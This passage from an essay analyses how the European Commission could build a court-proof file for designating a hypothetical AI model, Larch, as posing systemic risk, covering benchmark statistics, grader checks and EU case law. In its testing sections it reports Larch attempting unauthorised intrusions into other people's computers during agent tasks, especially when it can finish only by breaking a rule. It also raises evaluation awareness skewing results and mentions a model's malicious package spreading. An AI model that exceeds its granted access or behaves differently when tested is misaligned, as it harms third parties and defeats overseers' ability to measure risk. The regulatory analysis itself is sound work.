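The provider would then argue that the Commission has no accepted science to apply. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a page from the American standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge." In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI evaluation bodies that includes the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. That guidance leaves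 out propensity tests.

The Commission could answer that under *Pfizer* it need not wait until the science is complete. That argument works for propensity testing, but it does not excuse a missing confidence interval, which the provider could ask for without demanding new science. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, observes that evaluators usually report a single score and declare the higher one better, although the statistical methods for checking such claims are well established. When Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

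The provider would challenge the propensity test on the ground that Annex XIII does not mention propensities. It could also quote *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's own research centre. The study suggests that one sign of a suitable benchmark is that it measures general capabilities "rather than, for example, specific failure modes or propensities."

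The Commission could reply that the study covers only high-impact capabilities and does not state the Commission's official position. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), from the same series, proposes a "dual-trigger" approach that combines capability tests with safety benchmarks, but acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still in development. The Commission's case would be stronger if it used the propensity result only to show how likely harm was.

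The Commission has no good defence for leaving the university study out of its decision, and the court might annul the designation for that omission alone.

### Repairing the file

If the Commission withdraws the decision and starts again, the AI Office should write and date a plan before testing anything. The plan should name the version of Larch, the models for comparison, the tools, the token limit and the number of attempts, and state which results would lead the Commission not to designate Larch. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators decide what they are measuring before they start, estimate how many tasks they need, and record each later change to the method with its reason and effect.

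The plan also needs a threshold for misbehaviour. Levy and Perl argue that an authority should first set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions of use, then leave only the measurement to the testers. This separates a political choice from a technical one, much as the court did in *Pfizer*. For Larch, the Commission decides that unauthorised intrusions in more than 0.5 percent of ordinary runs would be a serious concern. The Commission should present this threshold as a judgement about one model, since a pass mark for all models might need a delegated act.

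The plan keeps the 10-point margin and explains that models that already have systemic risk status differ from one another by more than 10 points on similar tasks, so a smaller gap does not separate Larch from that group. The AI Office tests both models on 240 new tasks it has built. Larch solves 166 and Alder 172, and their results differ on 30 tasks. Comparing the models task by task gives an interval of −7 to +2 points for Larch's score minus Alder's, which is within the margin.

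The AI Office also tests Cedar, one of the most advanced models at the time, which solves 205. Larch does not match it. The Commission can still designate Larch if recital 111 allows a comparison with models like Alder, but better testing cannot settle that legal question. The Commission should state in its decision which reading of the Act it adopts and give the results of both comparisons.

Hacking tasks alone provide little evidence of generality. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest combining varied benchmarks into a single weighted score and comparing it with the score of a reference model that the authority chooses. All the models would be tested under the same written procedure. The method would suit Larch, but the Commission could not reuse their list of benchmarks unchanged. They recommend updating the list every six months, and in May 2025 they thought one of the six benchmarks, HumanEval,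 might already be too easy.

*Independent replication.* An outside laboratory repeats a third of the hacking tasks with its own software and adds some tasks that it designed. If the Commission appoints the laboratory as an independent expert, it must consider any contracts the laboratory has had with Larch's provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations also lets the provider object to the choice of experts, with reasons. The Commission should answer any objections in writing even if it keeps the experts, since the provider will probably raise them again in court.

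The file would include human checks of the grader. The AI Office now runs Larch 1,000 times, and the grader flags 58 runs. Three people read all 58 without knowing which model produced them, and confirm 31. They also read 200 runs that the grader passed and find one harmful run it missed. The confirmed rate is 3.1 percent, with an interval from 2.2 to 4.4, and the missed run suggests that the true rate is slightly higher. Because people read every flagged run, the Office doesn't need to estimate how often the flags are wrong.

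The readers should also check runs by the comparison models. A grader may misread one model's style more often than another's, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify using the same correction for different models. When two models have nearly the same score, even a small uncorrected bias can put the wrong one ahead.

*Realistic settings.* In half of the 1,000 runs, Larch gets the kind of instructions that customers write and has an honest way to finish the job. In the other half, it can finish only by breaking a rule. The readers confirm 9 intrusion attempts in the 500 ordinary runs and 22 in the 500 difficult ones. The rate in the ordinary runs is 1.8 percent, and its whole interval, 0.9 to 3.4 percent, is above the Commission's threshold. The Commission should report the two rates separately, because the provider could fairly object to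 an average. It would also have to discuss whether evaluation awareness affected either rate.

*A route from behaviour to large-scale harm.* The AI Office gives the ordinary jobs to Birch, an older and weaker model, which attempts intrusions in 10 of 500 runs. Larch doesn't attempt intrusions more often than Birch, but it is more dangerous because it gets into the other computer in 6 of its 9 attempts, while Birch fails in all 10. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, so the Commission has evidence that the risk depends on Larch's capabilities.

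Next, the Commission needs to know how often Larch works in similar conditions. Companies that host the model report that it performs 200,000 agent tasks a day for EU customers. In a sample of 5,000 tasks, 10 gave Larch comparable access to other people's computers, which would mean about 400 such tasks a day. If Larch attempts an intrusion in 1.8 percent of them and succeeds two-thirds of the time, it would carry out about five successful intrusions a day. Even with all three rates at the low end of their intervals, it would carry out about five a week.

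Five minor intrusions a day are not in themselves a large-scale harm. The Commission should explain how one intrusion could spread, for instance from a software supplier to its customers, as Claude Mythos 5's malicious package spread through a public repository. It should also describe the danger from people who deliberately use Larch to attack others, since that danger does not depend on the propensity test. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

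*Answers to contrary studies.* The university had given Larch a much smaller token limit. The AI Office repeats the original 60 tasks with that limit, and Larch solves 27, close to the university's 26. With the higher limit, it again solves 41. In its decision, the AI Office can now use these results to explain the disagreement, and can also explain why an attacker could afford the extra tokens.

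*The provider can contest the record.* Before the decision, the Commission sends the provider the plan, the results for each task and the logs of Larch's runs, and lets the provider's outside experts see the unpublished tasks. It keeps the random seeds, task identifiers and details of the software environment so that the experts can repeat the tests. If the provider finds errors in 15 tasks, the AI Office removes those tasks and sends the provider the recalculated interval. The Commission answers any remaining objections in its decision.

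### Grounds that can each stand alone

Even a careful file may contain a mistake that nobody notices until court. The designation is more likely to survive such a mistake if it rests on several grounds that would each be enough on their own. This rule appears in the Court of First Instance's *Honeywell v Commission* (2005), which concerned General Electric's plan to buy Honeywell, a maker of aircraft equipment. The Commission had prohibited the merger for several reasons, including overlaps between the companies' products and the danger that the merged company would bundle engines with other aircraft equipment.

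Honeywell concentrated its challenge on bundling. The court held that if a decision rests on several "pillars of reasoning" and each is enough to justify it, the court should in principle annul the decision only if every pillar is unlawful. If an applicant does not challenge one of those pillars, the court treats that pillar as lawful in that applicant's case. Honeywell therefore lost, whether or not it was right about bundling.

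In *General Electric Company v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), General Electric challenged more of the decision, and the Court of First Instance found serious errors in the Commission's analysis of bundling. It dismissed that case too, because the overlaps were enough to justify the prohibition. The General Court has since applied the rule in other fields. JD Supra's *Malle remains free for everyone* describes a trade mark case in which the owner challenged only one of the two grounds for declaring its mark invalid.

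The Commission nearly lost this advantage in *Honeywell*. It wrote in its defence that its findings justified the prohibition "only when taken together." It later called that statement "ill-considered" and argued that each finding was enough on its own. In a designation decision, the Commission should state which grounds are sufficient alone.

The obvious ground for designating Larch is its hacking capability, combined with the danger that people will use it to attack others. The Commission could add a ground based on reach if, for instance, 14,000 EU businesses had registered to use the provider's hosted version. According to CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre argues that large-scale use can make even less advanced models harmful to society. If the court held that reach alone is not enough, the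 designation would again depend on the hacking evidence.

The hacking evidence should therefore also come from more than one test. The outside laboratory's results could support the finding without the AI Office's, as long as the two tests do not share a weakness, such as the same faulty tasks.

The propensity finding should not be a separate ground, because the Act probably does not allow a designation based on misbehaviour alone. The decision should state that the hacking ground would stand without the propensity finding.

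The provider would object that separate grounds conflict with recital 111, which calls for an "overall assessment" of the Annex XIII criteria. The Commission can meet this objection by doing the overall assessment more than once. It would first weigh all seven criteria with all the evidence, then repeat the assessment without the propensity test, and again without the hacking results. If Larch would still qualify each time, the Commission can say so in the decision and explain why. If not, it should not claim that each ground is sufficient, because the judges will check.

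The table lists what the Commission would have to show and the evidence in Larch's repaired file that would meet each requirement.

| Legal requirement | Where it comes from | Evidence in the repaired file |
|---|---|---|
| The model is general-purpose | Article 3(63) | Scores on varied benchmarks, and a list of products that use Larch |
| Its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a) | Article 51(1)(b), recital 111 | The 240-task comparison with Alder, the margin and its justification, and Cedar's results |
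| The Commission considered every criterion | Annex XIII | A finding on each of the seven, including training data and user numbers |
| The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and could spread at scale | Article 3(65) | Birch's results, figures from hosting companies, and the route to large-scale harm |
| The evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent | *Tetra Laval* | Logs, the outside laboratory's results, and human checks of flagged runs |
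| The Commission examined all relevant factors | Titanium dioxide and coal tar pitch rulings | The grader's errors, the test's known limitations, and the repeat of the university study |
| The risk is more than conjecture | *Pfizer*, *Alpharma* | Confirmed intrusion attempts in ordinary conditions, with intervals |
| The experts are impartial | Article 41 of the Charter, *D & A Pharma* | Declarations of interests, and answers to the provider's objections |
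| The provider could respond to the final evidence | Article 41 of the Charter, *UPS* | The method, task results and logs, sent before the decision, and the Commission's replies |
| The decision gives adequate reasons and reflects current facts | Article 296 of the Treaty, Marketplace ruling | The calculations in the decision itself, and a last check for new versions of Larch |
| The burden is proportionate | Fipronil ruling | A note on the provider's costs and the likely effects of not acting |
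| An error in one ground does not defeat the decision | *Honeywell* | An explanation of which grounds are sufficient alone, and the repeated overall assessments |
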